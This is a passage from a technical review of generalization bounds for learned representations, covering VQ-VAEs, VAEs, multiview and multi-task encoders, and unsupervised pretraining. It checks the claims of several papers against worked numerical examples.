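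The paper does not calculate p for the mixture method. A small value would be hard to guarantee because the centers depend on the encoder, which also learns from every training example. Noise on the centers would therefore have to mask changes in the whole encoder.

The other extension lets the prior deviate from symmetry by a fixed factor, and by more than that with a small probability. At n = 50,000, even a one-in-a-million chance of a larger deviation raises the bound to about the maximum of h_D, so the guarantee is lost. The paper's conclusion that small deviations have little effect on the bound is correct only if the probability of a larger one shrinks exponentially with n.

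Even with a valid prior, the penalties in successful networks may be too large for a useful guarantee. The 2025 paper improves the rate from √(D/n) to roughly D/n when the training error is near zero. The average penalty must then be less than about 0.35 nats per latent to keep the bound on the test error below 100%. The best MNIST networks of Alemi and colleagues had penalties of at least 10 bits, or 7 nats, per image. Class-dependent priors and added noise reduce the penalty, but the 2025 paper reports accuracies and not D, so its experiments don't show whether the bound is below 100% for the trained networks.

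The theorem bounds the generalization gap, while the table reports test accuracy. Sefidgaran and colleagues wrote in 2023 that their class-dependent prior improved both the gap and test accuracy. The 2025 table does not include training accuracy, so the rise in test accuracy from 61.2% to 68.1% could reflect a smaller gap, a lower training error or both.

The gains could also have a simpler explanation. With one center per class and fixed variances, the lossy penalty is the squared distance between a latent mean and its class center, divided by √d. Unlike the standard normal prior, it gives the encoder direct information about the labels. It also pulls the latents of each class together, which makes the classes easier for a linear decoder to separate. Such a penalty could help even if description length had nothing to do with generalization. Comparing the mixture prior with other penalties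 that cluster latents by class would help separate the two explanations.

### Several encoders

In *Multiview Representation Learning via Distributed Joint Latent Space Structuring*, Sefidgaran, Krasnowski and Zaidi extend the method to systems with several encoders. Each encoder receives a different view of the same object, such as an image from one of several cameras, and sends its latent to a central decoder. The encoders can't communicate with each other, which raises the question of whether they should send overlapping or complementary information.

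Giving each encoder its own mixture penalty would count information repeatedly if it appears in several latents. Suppose two encoders each place their latents at one of 20 equally likely, well-separated centers, and the two centers always match. Separate penalties for identifying the centers add up to 2 ln 20, or 6.0 nats. With a joint prior that accounts for the match, the penalty is ln 20, or 3.0 nats.

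The joint prior is a mixture in which each component combines one center from every encoder. Each encoder sends the server the KL divergences between its latents and its own centers. The server computes each combination's weight and returns what each encoder needs to update its centers, along with the usual gradients. But the number of combinations grows very quickly. Eight encoders with 20 centers each would have 25.6 billion, so a large system needs fewer centers or has to ignore most combinations.

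A new bound supports the joint prior. It sums the description lengths for the separate encoders and subtracts a term that grows with the correlation between their latents. Sefidgaran and colleagues conclude that encoders may benefit from sending redundant information. This benefit applies to the generalization gap, but redundancy can also leave the decoder with less information about the label and so raise the training error.

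In the experiments, the views were either differently distorted copies of one image or different parts of it. The table gives test accuracy in percent, again averaged over five runs at the best β for each method.

| Views | Dataset | Separate standard normal priors | Joint mixture prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 lightly distorted copies | CIFAR-10 | 63.9 | 67.5 |
| Left and right parts | CIFAR-10 | 61.0 | 65.2 |
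| Left, right, upper and lower parts | CIFAR-10 | 64.7 | 67.4 |
| 8 heavily distorted copies | CIFAR-10 | 44.7 | 52.9 |
| 2 lightly distorted copies | CIFAR-100 | 44.1 | 46.8 |

The largest gain, 8.2 points, came with eight heavily distorted copies, where overlapping information should be especially useful because it lets the decoder average out the distortions. The method also works for predicting numbers, using one mixture for all examples instead of one per class. When estimating people's ages from photographs, it reduced the squared error only slightly, from 0.486 to 0.478 with light distortion and from 0.491 to 0.485 with medium distortion.

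These comparisons change two things at once, since the joint prior is both a mixture and shared between encoders. The single-encoder results suggest that the mixture alone would account for part of the gain. The main results do not include a comparison with separate mixture priors, which is needed to measure the benefit of sharing.

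## Decoders that reconstruct the input

The decoders discussed so far output a label. An autoencoder's decoder is trained to reproduce the input instead, so the training photographs don't need labels. A loss that measures how far the reconstruction is from the input replaces the error rate in the generalization gap. Replacing the label with the input also makes a bound harder to prove. Theorem 4 of Sefidgaran and colleagues relies on exchanging latents between examples with the same label, but two photographs of cats, which share a label, are almost never the same image.

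### Vector-quantized autoencoders

A vector-quantized autoencoder, or VQ-VAE, has a codebook of K vectors and processes an input x in three steps.

1. The encoder turns x into a vector f(x).
2. The model replaces f(x) with the nearest vector in the codebook, which is the latent.
3. The decoder turns this latent into a reconstruction.

Training fits the encoder, codebook and decoder together, typically to minimize the squared distance between input and reconstruction. For example, suppose the input X is uniform between 0 and 1 and the encoder passes it on unchanged. The codebook contains 0.2 and 0.8, which the decoder turns into 0.25 and 0.75. An input of 0.3 gets the nearest code, 0.2, and the reconstruction 0.25, for a loss of 0.0025. The average loss is 0.021, and the latent carries one bit.

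Some versions pick the code at random, with codes closer to f(x) more likely to be picked. Practical image models usually assign a code to each cell of a grid. The theory below gives each input a single code, so every combination of codes on the grid counts as a separate code. A 7 × 7 grid with 128 possible codes per cell has more than 10^103 combinations.

### Measuring parameters or latents

Many bounds for autoencoders come from PAC-Bayes theory, which applies to parameters drawn at random from a distribution that depends on the training data. Such a bound limits the average generalization gap under that distribution and grows with the KL divergence from the distribution to a prior.

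Futami and Fujisawa (2025), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for VQ-VAEs*, contrast their work with three earlier analyses. Two of them, by Epstein and Meir and by Chérief-Abdellatif and co-authors (2022), measure the complexity of the encoder's and decoder's parameters but don't isolate the role of the latents. The 2022 analysis proves a PAC-Bayes bound on the reconstruction loss.

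Mbacke and co-authors measured the KL divergence between the latents and a prior, but they assumed that the decoder does not learn from the training data. Their theorem also requires similar inputs to have similar latent distributions. Its bound includes the average distance between training inputs and new inputs, which need not shrink as the training set grows. *Embodied Active Learning of Generative Sensor-Object Models* (2024) appears to restate this theorem.

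Researchers are still developing parameter-based bounds. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Multivariate Linear Regression and Linear Autoencoders* (2025) presents what it calls the first PAC-Bayes bound for linear autoencoders, simple models used in recommender systems.

Futami and Fujisawa wanted a bound that depends on the encoder and the codes but not on the decoder, even when all three are learned from the same data.

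### Why swapping is harder without labels

The conditional mutual information bound from the section on output labels also applies to reconstruction. If no two inputs are more than a squared distance of Δ apart, then

gap ≤ Δ√(2 I(L; J | X²ⁿ) / n)

where L is the list of losses on all 2n training and ghost inputs, X²ⁿ is the list of those inputs, and J is again the list of coin tosses. But different tosses change the decoder as well as the latents. Futami and Fujisawa split the information into two terms. One is what the decoder's parameters reveal about the tosses, and the other is what the codes reveal to somebody who already knows the decoder. Neither term describes the codes alone.

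For classifiers, Sefidgaran and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping the trained model fixed and swapping only the latents of examples with the same label. A classifier's loss depends on the latent and the label, so swapping the latents of two cat images swaps their losses. An autoencoder's loss depends on the latent and the input itself. Because two examples rarely have the same input, a prior that swapped latents only between examples with the same target could rarely swap any.

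Futami and Fujisawa therefore allow swaps between different inputs and account for the mismatch. They add and subtract the loss that results from pairing ghost inputs with the codes of training inputs, which splits the gap into two parts:

- the code part, which is the loss of ghost inputs with their own codes minus their loss with the training codes
- the target part, which is the loss of ghost inputs with the training codes minus the loss of training inputs with those same codes

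The code part keeps the target fixed, so swapping codes at random makes it average out to zero. For squared loss, the expected target part equals the average of

2 (S_m − E[X]) · X̂_m

where S_m is a training input and X̂_m is its reconstruction. It measures how closely reconstructions follow their inputs. Any useful autoencoder makes this large, even if it generalizes perfectly. In the toy example, the target part is 0.125 and the code part is −0.125, so the two cancel. A proof that bounds them separately can't take advantage of this.

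### Two priors

Theorem 2 of the paper does bound them separately, with a different prior for each part. The code part needs a prior that exchanges training and ghost codes, and random swaps within training–ghost pairs are enough. The target part needs a prior that gives every training example the same code distribution. The sum then contains only the difference between the average training input and the expected input, which shrinks like 1/√n. Swaps within pairs don't achieve this, because a code can move only between the two members of its own pair, so Futami and Fujisawa use a prior that doesn't depend on the data. The result is

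gap ≤ 2Δ√((D₁ + D₂) / n) + Δ/√n

where D₁ is the expected KL divergence from the training codes to the data-independent prior, and D₂ is the expected KL divergence from all 2n codes to the prior that swaps within pairs. Both are conditional on the trained encoder and codebook. The decoder doesn't appear.

D₁ normally grows in proportion to n, so the bound does not vanish as n increases. With the best prior, which matches the overall frequencies of the codes, D₁/n is the mutual information between an input and its code. It could approach zero only if the codes stopped carrying information about the inputs, and the decoder could not then reconstruct them. For a deterministic encoder that uses 128 codes equally often, D₁/n is 4.85 nats and the bound is at least 4.4Δ, which is vacuous because the loss can't exceed Δ.

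### Shuffling all 2n codes

Theorem 3 replaces both priors with one. It shuffles all 2n codes together, so that every position has the same average code distribution and training codes can change places with ghost codes. One prior now handles both parts of the gap, and D₁ disappears:

gap ≤ 3Δ√(D / n) + Δ/√n

D is the expected KL divergence from the joint distribution of the 2n codes to the average of that distribution over all (2n)! orderings of the codes, given the inputs and the trained encoder. The theorem assumes independent examples from one distribution, a bounded data space, squared loss and a finite codebook. It allows joint training of the encoder and decoder and bounds the average gap over training sets.

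Futami and Fujisawa claim that this bound tends to zero under further conditions. They show that D is at most the sum of two terms: the information the encoder and codebook hold about the training set, and the information the codes give about the shuffle. The encoder term has to grow more slowly than n, and whether it does depends on the training algorithm. To bound the code term, they assume a deterministic encoder from a class with finite Natarajan dimension, which generalizes VC dimension to more than two classes. They conclude that the code term is of order log n, so the bound shrinks roughly like √(log n / n).

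The last step is invalid. It counts the ways an encoder can assign codes to 2n inputs in a fixed order, but the codes in the theorem appear in shuffled order, and that order also carries information. For a deterministic encoder, whether fixed or learned, D is the number of nats needed to identify the correct arrangement of the 2n codes among all possible arrangements. When n is much larger than the number of codes, D/n is therefore about twice the entropy of the codes and doesn't shrink as n grows.

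The table compares illustrative calculations of the bounds for the toy example, with Δ = 1 and n = 10,000. The decoder outputs the average of the training inputs that share a code.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Actual expected gap | 0.000008 |
| Direct bound for a fixed encoder, 3Δ√(K/n) | 0.042 |
| Theorem 2 | 2.05 |
| Theorem 3 | 3.54 |

The direct bound holds for any decoder whose outputs lie in the data space. With a fixed encoder, the expected gap can only come from errors in estimating each code's frequency and the mean of the inputs assigned to it. Theorem 3 gives a larger bound here than Theorem 2, which it was meant to improve on. For any deterministic encoder with few codes compared with n, Theorem 3's bound is below Δ only if the entropy of the codes is less than about 0.056 nats (0.08 bits).

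The lack of class labels matters most when the decoder reconstructs the input. In a classifier that gives all cats one code and all dogs another, swapping latents within each class changes nothing, so the description length is zero. Without labels, the prior also shuffles codes between cats and dogs. The KL divergence then measures everything the codes reveal about the inputs, including the information a decoder needs to reconstruct them well.

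The claimed rate is false in general, so a better proof can't establish it. Suppose X takes a million equally likely values, evenly spaced from 0 to 1, and a fixed encoder gives each value its own code. After training on 10,000 examples, the decoder reproduces the training inputs exactly and outputs 0.5 for any code it has not seen. Its training loss is zero and its expected test loss is about 0.08. But because the encoder does not depend on the training set and can assign codes in only one way, both of Futami and Fujisawa's information terms are zero, and their claimed rate would limit the gap to at most 0.01. The direct bound avoids this problem because it grows with K.

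The paper's Theorem 4 covers encoders that choose codes at random. It measures the complexity of the class of possible encoders by replacing each one with an approximation accurate to within δ. The claimed rate is √(d_φ d_z log n / n) for d_φ encoder parameters and d_z latent dimensions. The paper sets δ to order 1/n, which leaves one term of the bound constant as n grows. Setting δ to 1/n² would make that term shrink, but the proof would still count codes in a fixed order. The million-value example therefore contradicts this theorem too if the encoder nearly always picks the closest code.

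### Testing larger decoders

Futami and Fujisawa also tested whether decoder size affects the gap. They trained a VQ-VAE with random code assignment on up to 4,000 MNIST digits, using 128 codes and a latent dimension of 64. They enlarged the decoder by adding residual blocks, which are standard groups of layers, with about 74,000 parameters each. The gap hardly changed. They found the same on CIFAR-10, with up to 20,000 training images, and in a further test on four datasets with 256 codes. Increasing the latent dimension did tend to increase the gap.

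The result was less clear for an ordinary VQ-VAE, which always picks the nearest code. Its gap grew as the decoder went from two to six blocks and changed little after that. Futami and Fujisawa point out that this doesn't contradict an upper bound, since the gap can vary below it. They also suggest that a larger decoder may change what the encoder learns, because the two are trained together.

These experiments are useful evidence about decoders, but they don't test the theorems. A bound above Δ is compatible with any gap, including one that grows rapidly with the size of the decoder. The leveling-off could have a simpler cause. For a finite set of codes, a deterministic decoder is a list with one reconstruction per code. Once a network can fit the training set by setting each reconstruction freely, extra layers add no new kind of function, although they may affect which list training finds.

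As with classifiers, a small gap alone doesn't make a good model. If K = 1, the expected gap is at most Δ/√n for any decoder, but every input gets the same reconstruction.

### From reconstructions to generated data

A VQ-VAE can also generate new data. The developer draws a code at random from a prior and passes it to the decoder. To measure how closely the generated data match real data, Futami and Fujisawa use the 2-Wasserstein distance W₂. Its square is like the Wasserstein distance described earlier, but with squared distances. Their Theorem 5 implies

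expected W₂² ≤ 2 × training loss + 4Δ√(2D₁/n) + 2Δ/√n

The proof first relates the real distribution to the reconstructions of the training set, then relates those reconstructions to the generated data. The bound suggests keeping the reconstruction loss low and the codes close to the prior, as many VQ-VAE training methods already do.

However, the bound again contains D₁/n, which is always ln K with a deterministic encoder and a uniform prior. For 128 codes, the middle term is 12.5Δ, although W₂² can't exceed Δ. The generated data could still be excellent. If the training inputs use all the codes equally often, drawing codes uniformly reproduces the distribution of the training reconstructions exactly. The bound is large even then because it compares each input's code with the prior, instead of comparing the overall code frequencies with it.

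Chen, Zhu and Shkurti (2025), in *Generalization in VAE and Diffusion Models*, keep a separate term for the decoder, which they call the generator. Their bound on the gap is

(√2 R / n) · Σ √( D_i + I(X̂_i; X_i | U_i) )

where R measures how widely the loss varies, and D_i is the expected KL divergence from the latent of training input i to the prior. The term I(X̂_i; X_i | U_i) is the information that the reconstruction has about the input beyond what the latent provides. It can detect a decoder that has memorized training examples.

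Their gap, however, is the average difference between a generated item and an unrelated real one, minus the training reconstruction loss. Suppose the data are uniform between 0 and 1, and a model reconstructs them perfectly and generates new numbers from the same distribution. Two independent draws differ by 1/3 on average, so the gap under absolute loss is 1/3 even for this perfect model. The decoder term therefore doesn't rule out a decoder-free bound on ordinary reconstruction.

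Chen and colleagues also apply their framework to diffusion models, which add noise to data step by step and learn to reverse the process. The encoder's term dominates when the diffusion time is short. When the time is long, that term vanishes but the generator's term remains, so more diffusion steps do not necessarily improve generalization.

### Gaussian latents

Many autoencoders have continuous latents. A standard variational autoencoder, or VAE, has a Gaussian encoder and a KL penalty like that of the variational information bottleneck, but its decoder reconstructs the input. In 2026, Futami and Fujisawa, in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for VAEs*, extended their approach to these models. They take n examples, hold out one at random and train on the others. For a jointly trained encoder and decoder, they state

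gap ≤ Δ/√(n−1) + (3nΔ / (√2 (n−1))) · √(I_Z + I_φ)

where I_Z is the information that the latents reveal about which example was held out, given the encoder and all n inputs, and I_φ is the information that the encoder's parameters reveal about it. The proof divides the latent space into cells, applies the argument for discrete codes, and then lets the cells shrink.

For large n, the bound is below Δ only if the two terms add up to less than about 0.22 nats. The proof compares different arrangements of the latents, with the held-out example in a fixed place, so if each input can be identified from its latent, so can the held-out example. The terms then add up to ln n, whether or not the encoder has overfitted. For n = 30,000, this is 10.3 nats, and the bound is 6.8Δ. The bound is therefore useful only when the latents are so noisy that inputs can hardly be told apart from them.

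Estimates of I_Z nevertheless tracked the gap closely in experiments. Futami and Fujisawa trained VAEs on 30,000 images from each of three datasets and varied the weight β of the KL penalty from 0.01 to 10. Across 60 runs per dataset, the Pearson correlation between I_Z and the absolute gap was 0.93 on MNIST, 0.90 on Fashion-MNIST (small images of clothing) and 0.92 on CIFAR-10. The correlations for I_φ were 0.43, −0.56 and −0.33.

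All the models for a given dataset had the same architecture and differed in β and the data split. A larger β forces the latents to carry less information and may shrink the gap for the same reason, so the correlations don't show that I_Z would predict the gap across models with different encoders. The reported results are for the gap, not the test loss.

The bound also extends to VAEs with several layers of latents, where it uses the smallest value from any layer. In models with four latent layers, this minimum had the same correlations with the gap as the deepest layer's value. On Fashion-MNIST, the first layer's value had a higher correlation, 0.95 against 0.88 for the minimum. The layer with the smallest bound therefore need not be the one that best tracks the gap, as with the generalization funnel in deep classifiers.

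### What wide autoencoders can fit

A separate line of theory concerns how well an autoencoder can fit the data distribution. *Beyond Linear and Overcomplete Regimes* (Das, Esser and colleagues, 2026) studies nonlinear autoencoders with a one-dimensional bottleneck, where the encoder and decoder each have one hidden layer of N units. It uses a mean-field analysis, which replaces the individual units with a probability distribution over their parameters as N goes to infinity, and derives equations for how the encoder's and decoder's distributions change during training.

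The bottleneck makes this harder than it is for an ordinary two-layer network. Changing one encoder unit changes the latent that every decoder unit receives, so the encoder and decoder equations depend on each other.

Das and colleagues compare the expected reconstruction loss of finite and infinite-width networks, under assumptions that include bounded data and parameters and a smooth activation function. They prove that over a fixed training time T, the loss of a finite network stays within about e^(CT²)/√N of the infinite-width loss with high probability, if the training steps are small enough. They also prove that the lowest loss a finite network can reach is within order 1/N of the infinite-width optimum, and outline an extension to bottlenecks with any fixed number of dimensions.

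The constant C is at least 1,000 even if all the bounds in the assumptions equal 1, so a guarantee at T = 1 would need more than 10^868 hidden units. The theorem is informative only for much shorter times or in the infinite-width limit. The result about the optimum does not have this exponential factor.

Both results concern the fit, not the generalization gap. N is the number of hidden units, and the loss is averaged over the data distribution and not compared with the loss on a finite training set. A wide autoencoder may be able to come close to the infinite-width optimum and still overfit when trained on few examples.

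## Learning the encoder from other data

A developer can train an autoencoder on unlabelled photographs, keep only the encoder, and fit a classifier to its latents using a small labelled set. Theory supports two-stage training most clearly in this setting. If the developer fixes the encoder before looking at the labelled examples, those examples only have to determine the classifier, which acts as the new decoder, as in the earlier count of decoders for 64 codes. The encoder can then be very complex, provided there is enough other data to learn it from.

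Most theorems on this subject bound the excess error, which is the expected test error minus the test error of the best model of the assumed form. The excess error is large for the classifier that always answers "cat", even though that classifier's generalization gap is small.

### One encoder for many tasks

Suppose the other data come from T source tasks, each with n₁ labelled examples. One task might be to decide whether a photograph shows a cat, and another whether it was taken outdoors. The tasks share an encoder, but each has its own decoder. The developer fits the encoder and the T decoders together, then freezes the encoder and fits a new decoder to n₂ examples of a target task.

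Jonathan Baxter gave an early general analysis of this setting in 2000, which *Bridging Lifelong and Multi-Task Representation Learning via Algorithm and Complexity Measure* (2025) restates with explicit constants. Let C_enc and C_dec be roughly the logarithms of the number of distinguishable encoders and decoders. Apart from smaller terms, the generalization gap averaged over the source tasks is at most ε with high probability if

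n₁ ≥ (64/ε²) · (C_enc/T + C_dec)

The tasks therefore divide among themselves the examples needed to learn the encoder. With C_enc = 10,000, C_dec = 100 and ε = 0.1, a single task would need about 65 million examples, while 100 tasks would need about 1.3 million each. The constants are large, but this is a 50-fold reduction in examples per task.

Baxter's bound above covers the tasks used in training. Maurer, Pontil and Romera-Paredes (2015), in *The Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning*, also analyzed new tasks, assuming that source and target tasks are random draws from the same distribution of tasks. For typical model classes, their bound on the excess error for the source tasks has the order 1/√(n₁T) + 1/√n₁. For a new task with as many examples as each source task, it has the order

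1/√T + 1/√n₁

The term for the encoder now shrinks only with the number of tasks, T. If each task consisted of a single repeated input–label pair, a thousand examples of a task would provide no more information than one, so the developer would in effect have only T examples from which to learn what tasks are like. More examples per task therefore can't remove the 1/√T term without a further assumption.

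Maurer and colleagues also analyzed when sharing an encoder helps. In their linear model, the benefit depends on the ratio of the latent dimension to the effective dimension of the inputs. When the two are about equal, sharing helps little. For a classification problem with d input dimensions and k latent dimensions, they proved an advantage over a broad class of single-task methods when n₁ is much larger than k but much smaller than d, and T is much larger than k²d. The constants in the bounds are so large that, with k = 10, the guarantee beats the limit for single-task learning only with tens of billions of tasks or more. Their simulations nevertheless broadly agreed with the theory.

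### A linear example

Du, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*, removed the 1/√T limit by assuming that the source tasks cover everything the target task needs. In their simplest model, the encoder multiplies a d-dimensional input by a matrix to give k latent coordinates, and each decoder is a weighted sum of those coordinates. The labels are numbers with Gaussian noise of variance σ². Up to a constant factor, their Theorem 4.1 bounds the excess squared error by

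σ² · ( dk·log(κn₁)/(c·n₁T) + (k + log(1/δ))/n₂ )

Here c measures how well the source inputs cover the directions in which the target inputs vary, and κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest variance in any direction across the source tasks. All n₁T source examples help estimate the encoder's dk entries, so the target examples are needed only to estimate the k decoder weights. Ordinary linear regression on the target task alone estimates d weights, so its error is about σ²d/n₂.

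Take d = 1,000, k = 10, T = 100, n₁ = 2,000 and n₂ = 200. With σ², c and the logarithms set to 1, the two-stage figure is

dk/(n₁T) + k/n₂ = 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10

while the direct figure is d/n₂ = 5. This illustrative calculation makes the advantage look larger than it is. The formula d/n₂ describes ordinary regression only when there are more examples than weights, and here there are five times as many weights as examples. If signal and noise have equal variance, always predicting zero gives an excess error of 1. The best possible direct method would get about 0.9 if the weights have no known structure and every input direction has the same variance.

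The two-stage figure is also optimistic. Including log(κn₁), which is about 7.6 when κ = 1, raises the total from 0.10 to 0.43. The theorem also requires n₁ to be much larger than d, but here n₁ is 2,000 and d is 1,000. Two-stage training probably has an advantage in this example, but one much smaller than a factor of 50.

Comparing two upper bounds can't by itself prove an advantage, because the bound for direct learning may be loose. A lower bound for direct learning avoids this problem. *Transformers are almost optimal metalearners for linear classification* (2025) gives one for two Gaussian classes whose centers lie at distance R on opposite sides of the origin. If R is not too small, any method that uses only the target task needs on the order of d/R⁴ examples to reach a small constant error, where d is the input dimension. Direct learning therefore can't avoid the dependence on d in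 this setting. For a method that already knows the k-dimensional subspace containing the centers, the corresponding lower bound has k in place of d.

Du and colleagues also assume that the developer finds the encoder and decoders with the lowest training error, which is a non-convex problem. *Near-optimal and Efficient First-Order Algorithm for Multi-Task Learning with Shared Linear Representation* (2026) analyzes an efficient algorithm that starts from random values. According to the paper, existing proof techniques for such methods require about dk² examples per source task, or 100,000 in the example. The paper's bound for the target task is of order dk²/(n₁T) + k/n₂, or 0.55 in the example. In a setting like that of Du and colleagues, the paper recovers the tighter bound of dk/(n₁T) + k/n₂.

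In this theory, a penalty on large parameters can also serve as the bottleneck, even when the latent has many dimensions. Du and colleagues prove related results for wide linear encoders and two-layer networks trained with weight decay, which is such a penalty. These results depend on a norm of the parameters instead of the number of latent coordinates, and all the source examples still count toward learning the encoder.

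### Why the source tasks have to be diverse

A source task provides information only about the parts of the latent that its decoder uses. Suppose an ideal latent for animal photographs has two coordinates, size and color, but every source label depends only on size. An encoder that keeps only size then does perfectly on all the source tasks, however many there are. If the target label depends only on color, and color is unrelated to size, no decoder trained on this latent can beat guessing.

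Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, turned this into a general condition. Take any alternative encoder and refit the best decoder for each task. Let the source loss be the extra error this encoder causes on average over the source tasks, and let the target loss be the extra error it causes on the worst target task under consideration. The source tasks are diverse, with parameter ν, if every alternative encoder satisfies

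target loss ≤ source loss / ν

up to a small additive error. In the example, discarding color gives a source loss of zero and a positive target loss, so no value of ν works. If one source task in 100 used color and the rest used size, the condition could hold, but with a small ν.

The resulting bound also covers nonlinear encoders and decoders and many kinds of loss. For typical model classes, it has the order

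(1/ν) · √((C_enc + T·C_dec)/(n₁T)) + √(C_dec/n₂)

Training without the source tasks gives a bound of roughly √((C_enc + C_dec)/n₂). The two-stage bound is better when source data are plentiful, target data are scarce and ν is not too small.

But ν can be small even when the tasks are as diverse as possible. In the linear case, it is proportional to the smallest eigenvalue of the average of αα^⊤ over the source tasks, where α is a task's vector of decoder weights. If these vectors have length 1, the k eigenvalues add up to 1, so the smallest is at most 1/k. For the example with k = 10, the bound that Tripuraneni and colleagues derive for logistic regression is about 8 with constants set to 1, while their figure for direct learning, √(d/n₂), is 2.2. The general theorem therefore doesn't establish an advantage over direct learning at these sample sizes.

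Du and colleagues avoid this loss by assuming that the target decoder is random and favors no direction. If the target is fixed and may depend on the least-covered direction, their bound is up to k times larger. With constants and logarithms again set to 1, the bound rises from 0.10 to 0.60.

Some need for coverage would remain even with better proofs. *The Geometry of Multitask Learning* (2026) shows that the best rates any method can guarantee for estimating a shared linear encoder depend on the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of the tasks' covariance. The paper's upper and lower bounds agree for linear regression and classification, and they agree up to logarithmic factors for labels with additive noise.

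Tasks may also share only part of an encoder. *Representation Retrieval Learning for Heterogeneous Data Integration* (2025) models the encoder as a dictionary of features, and each task uses some of them. A feature adds less to the error bound when several tasks use it, even if the others don't. If no two tasks share a feature, the bound is no better than for learning each task separately.

Sharing is harder still when the developer doesn't know which source tasks are relevant. *When More Data Doesn't Help* (2026) proves that, in general, no method can do as well from the data alone as it could if it knew how useful each task was. This holds even if all the tasks have the same optimal classifier, which is a stronger assumption than sharing an encoder. It doesn't contradict the positive results above, because those assume more structure.

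### Pretraining without labels

Unlabelled data are usually cheaper than labelled source tasks. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Provable Advantage of Unsupervised Pretraining*, studied a general two-stage method. The developer first fits a model of how inputs and latents occur together, choosing the one that gives m unlabelled inputs the highest probability. With this model fixed, the developer then fits a decoder to n labelled examples. The bound on the excess error has the order

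√(C_enc/m) + √(C_dec/n)

compared with √(C_joint/n) for learning everything from the labelled data, where C_joint measures the complexity of encoder and decoder together.

The table uses C_enc = 10,000, C_dec = 100 and C_joint ≈ 10,000, with all constants set to 1. It is an illustrative calculation.

| Labelled examples, n | Two-stage, m = 1 million | Two-stage, m = 100 million | Labelled data only |
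|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 3.16 |
| 10,000 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 1.00 |
| 100,000 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

Pretraining on a million unlabelled inputs reduces the figure from 1.0 to 0.20 at n = 10,000. The advantage disappears at about 810,000 labelled examples, and at a million the two-stage figure is slightly worse, at 0.11 compared with 0.10 without pretraining. This is because the frozen encoder's errors from pretraining contribute 0.10 however many labels the developer adds. A hundred times more unlabelled data would reduce that contribution to 0.01.

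These numbers are for comparing rates and are not guarantees. In the theorem, the pretraining term is 12κL√(C_enc/m), where L is the largest possible loss and κ depends on the problem. (This κ is unrelated to the variance ratio in the linear example.) Even with κ = L = 1, the term is 1.2 at m = 1 million, which is vacuous as a bound on an error rate because an error rate can't exceed 1. Reducing the term to 0.10 takes 144 million unlabelled inputs.

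The factor κ comes from the condition that links pretraining to the task. A model can fit the distribution of inputs perfectly and still have the wrong latents. Ge and colleagues therefore require that the error in the relation between inputs and latents be at most κ times the error in the distribution of inputs. They do not count differences that the decoder can undo. For example, if the latent is a cluster number, swapping clusters 1 and 2 does no harm because the decoder can swap their labels too.

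The condition fails if the inputs are standard Gaussian and the latent is AX for an unknown matrix A. The inputs have the same distribution whatever A is, so unlabelled data gives no information about A, and pretraining on it doesn't help with any task that depends on AX.

Ge and colleagues show that the condition holds in several standard models. In one, r hidden factors generate a d-dimensional input, and the label is a noisy linear function of the same factors. If the factors' strength is held constant, the excess error is of order d/m + r/n, compared with d/n for ordinary regression. But the bound on κ grows rapidly as the weakest factor becomes harder to detect. It increases a thousandfold if that factor's strength, measured by the smallest singular value of the loading matrix, falls from 1 to 0.1 while the strongest factor's stays at 1.

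In another model, the inputs form K Gaussian clusters and the label depends on the cluster. The theorem requires the centers to be at least 100√(d·log K) apart, while a typical point is only about √d from its own center. With clusters this far apart, simple clustering would work well, and the theorem has little bearing on clusters that overlap.

More recent work replaces some of these bounds with exact errors. *Optimal Representation Size* (2026) studies an encoder that uses principal component analysis (PCA) to keep the directions in which unlabelled inputs vary most, and a decoder fitted by linear regression on separate labelled data. With abundant unlabelled data and few labels, the smallest latent generalizes best. With limited unlabelled data, a larger latent generalizes better, probably because a badly estimated direction does less harm when the decoder can use others. The paper also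 calculates how many unlabelled inputs can replace one labelled example.

The best bottleneck therefore depends on how well the developer can learn the encoder and on the task. *Theoretical Foundations of Representation Learning using Unlabeled Data* (2025) points out that PCA is a poor choice when the features that matter for the label don't align with the directions of greatest variance, since the latent may then lose information about the label.

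*On the Asymptotics of Self-Supervised Pre-training* (2026) examines when more pretraining stops helping. As the ratio m/n grows, the contribution of pretraining error vanishes and the risk approaches that of linear regression with the right latents. Only more labels can then reduce the risk. In *Provable Target Sample Complexity Improvements as Pre-Trained Models Scale*, Fukuchi, Hataya and Matsui (2026) model methods that adjust a small part of a pretrained network and prove that a better pretrained model reduces the number of target examples needed.

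### Using the same inputs without their labels

A developer with no extra data can still train the encoder on the inputs of the labelled set, without the labels. Bansal, Kaplun and Barak (2020) analyze this method in *For self-supervised learning, Rationality implies generalization, provably*. The encoder learns from a self-supervised task, such as mapping two distorted copies of an image to similar latents, and a simple decoder then learns to predict the labels from the latents. The encoder can't memorize the labels because it never receives them, though it may memorize every input.

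Their analysis compares normal training with a second run in which a fraction η of the training labels, usually 5%, is replaced by random ones. They always measure accuracy against the original labels. The generalization gap is then at most the sum of three parts, with any negative part counted as zero:

- The robustness gap is the fall in training accuracy caused by the label noise.
- The memorization gap is the accuracy on all training examples in the noisy run minus the accuracy on the mislabelled ones.
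- The rationality gap is the accuracy on the mislabelled training examples minus the test accuracy in the normal run.

For example, one of their models, a ResNet-50 trained with the self-supervised method SimCLR on CIFAR-10, had a training accuracy of 93.97%, which label noise reduced to 93.75%. Accuracy was 92.97% on the mislabelled examples and 92.00% on the test set. The differences between successive figures are 0.22, 0.78 and 0.97 percentage points, which add up to the 1.97-point gap between training and test accuracy.

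The main theorem bounds the memorization gap by

(1/η) · √(C/(2n))

where C measures how much the decoder's mistakes reveal about the label noise. The complexity of the encoder does not appear, because the noise affects only the decoder. (The proof treats the share of wrong labels as η, but a random label is sometimes right, so with ten classes the bound should be about 11% larger.)

C is at most the decoder's description length, but that is usually too large to give a useful bound. At n = 50,000 and η = 0.05, the bound is below 100% only if C is below 250 nats, and a linear decoder with 2,048 latent coordinates and ten classes has more than 20,000 weights. Bansal and colleagues therefore estimated C directly by repeating the noisy run 20 times on CIFAR-10. For the SimCLR model above, their estimate was about 6 nats.

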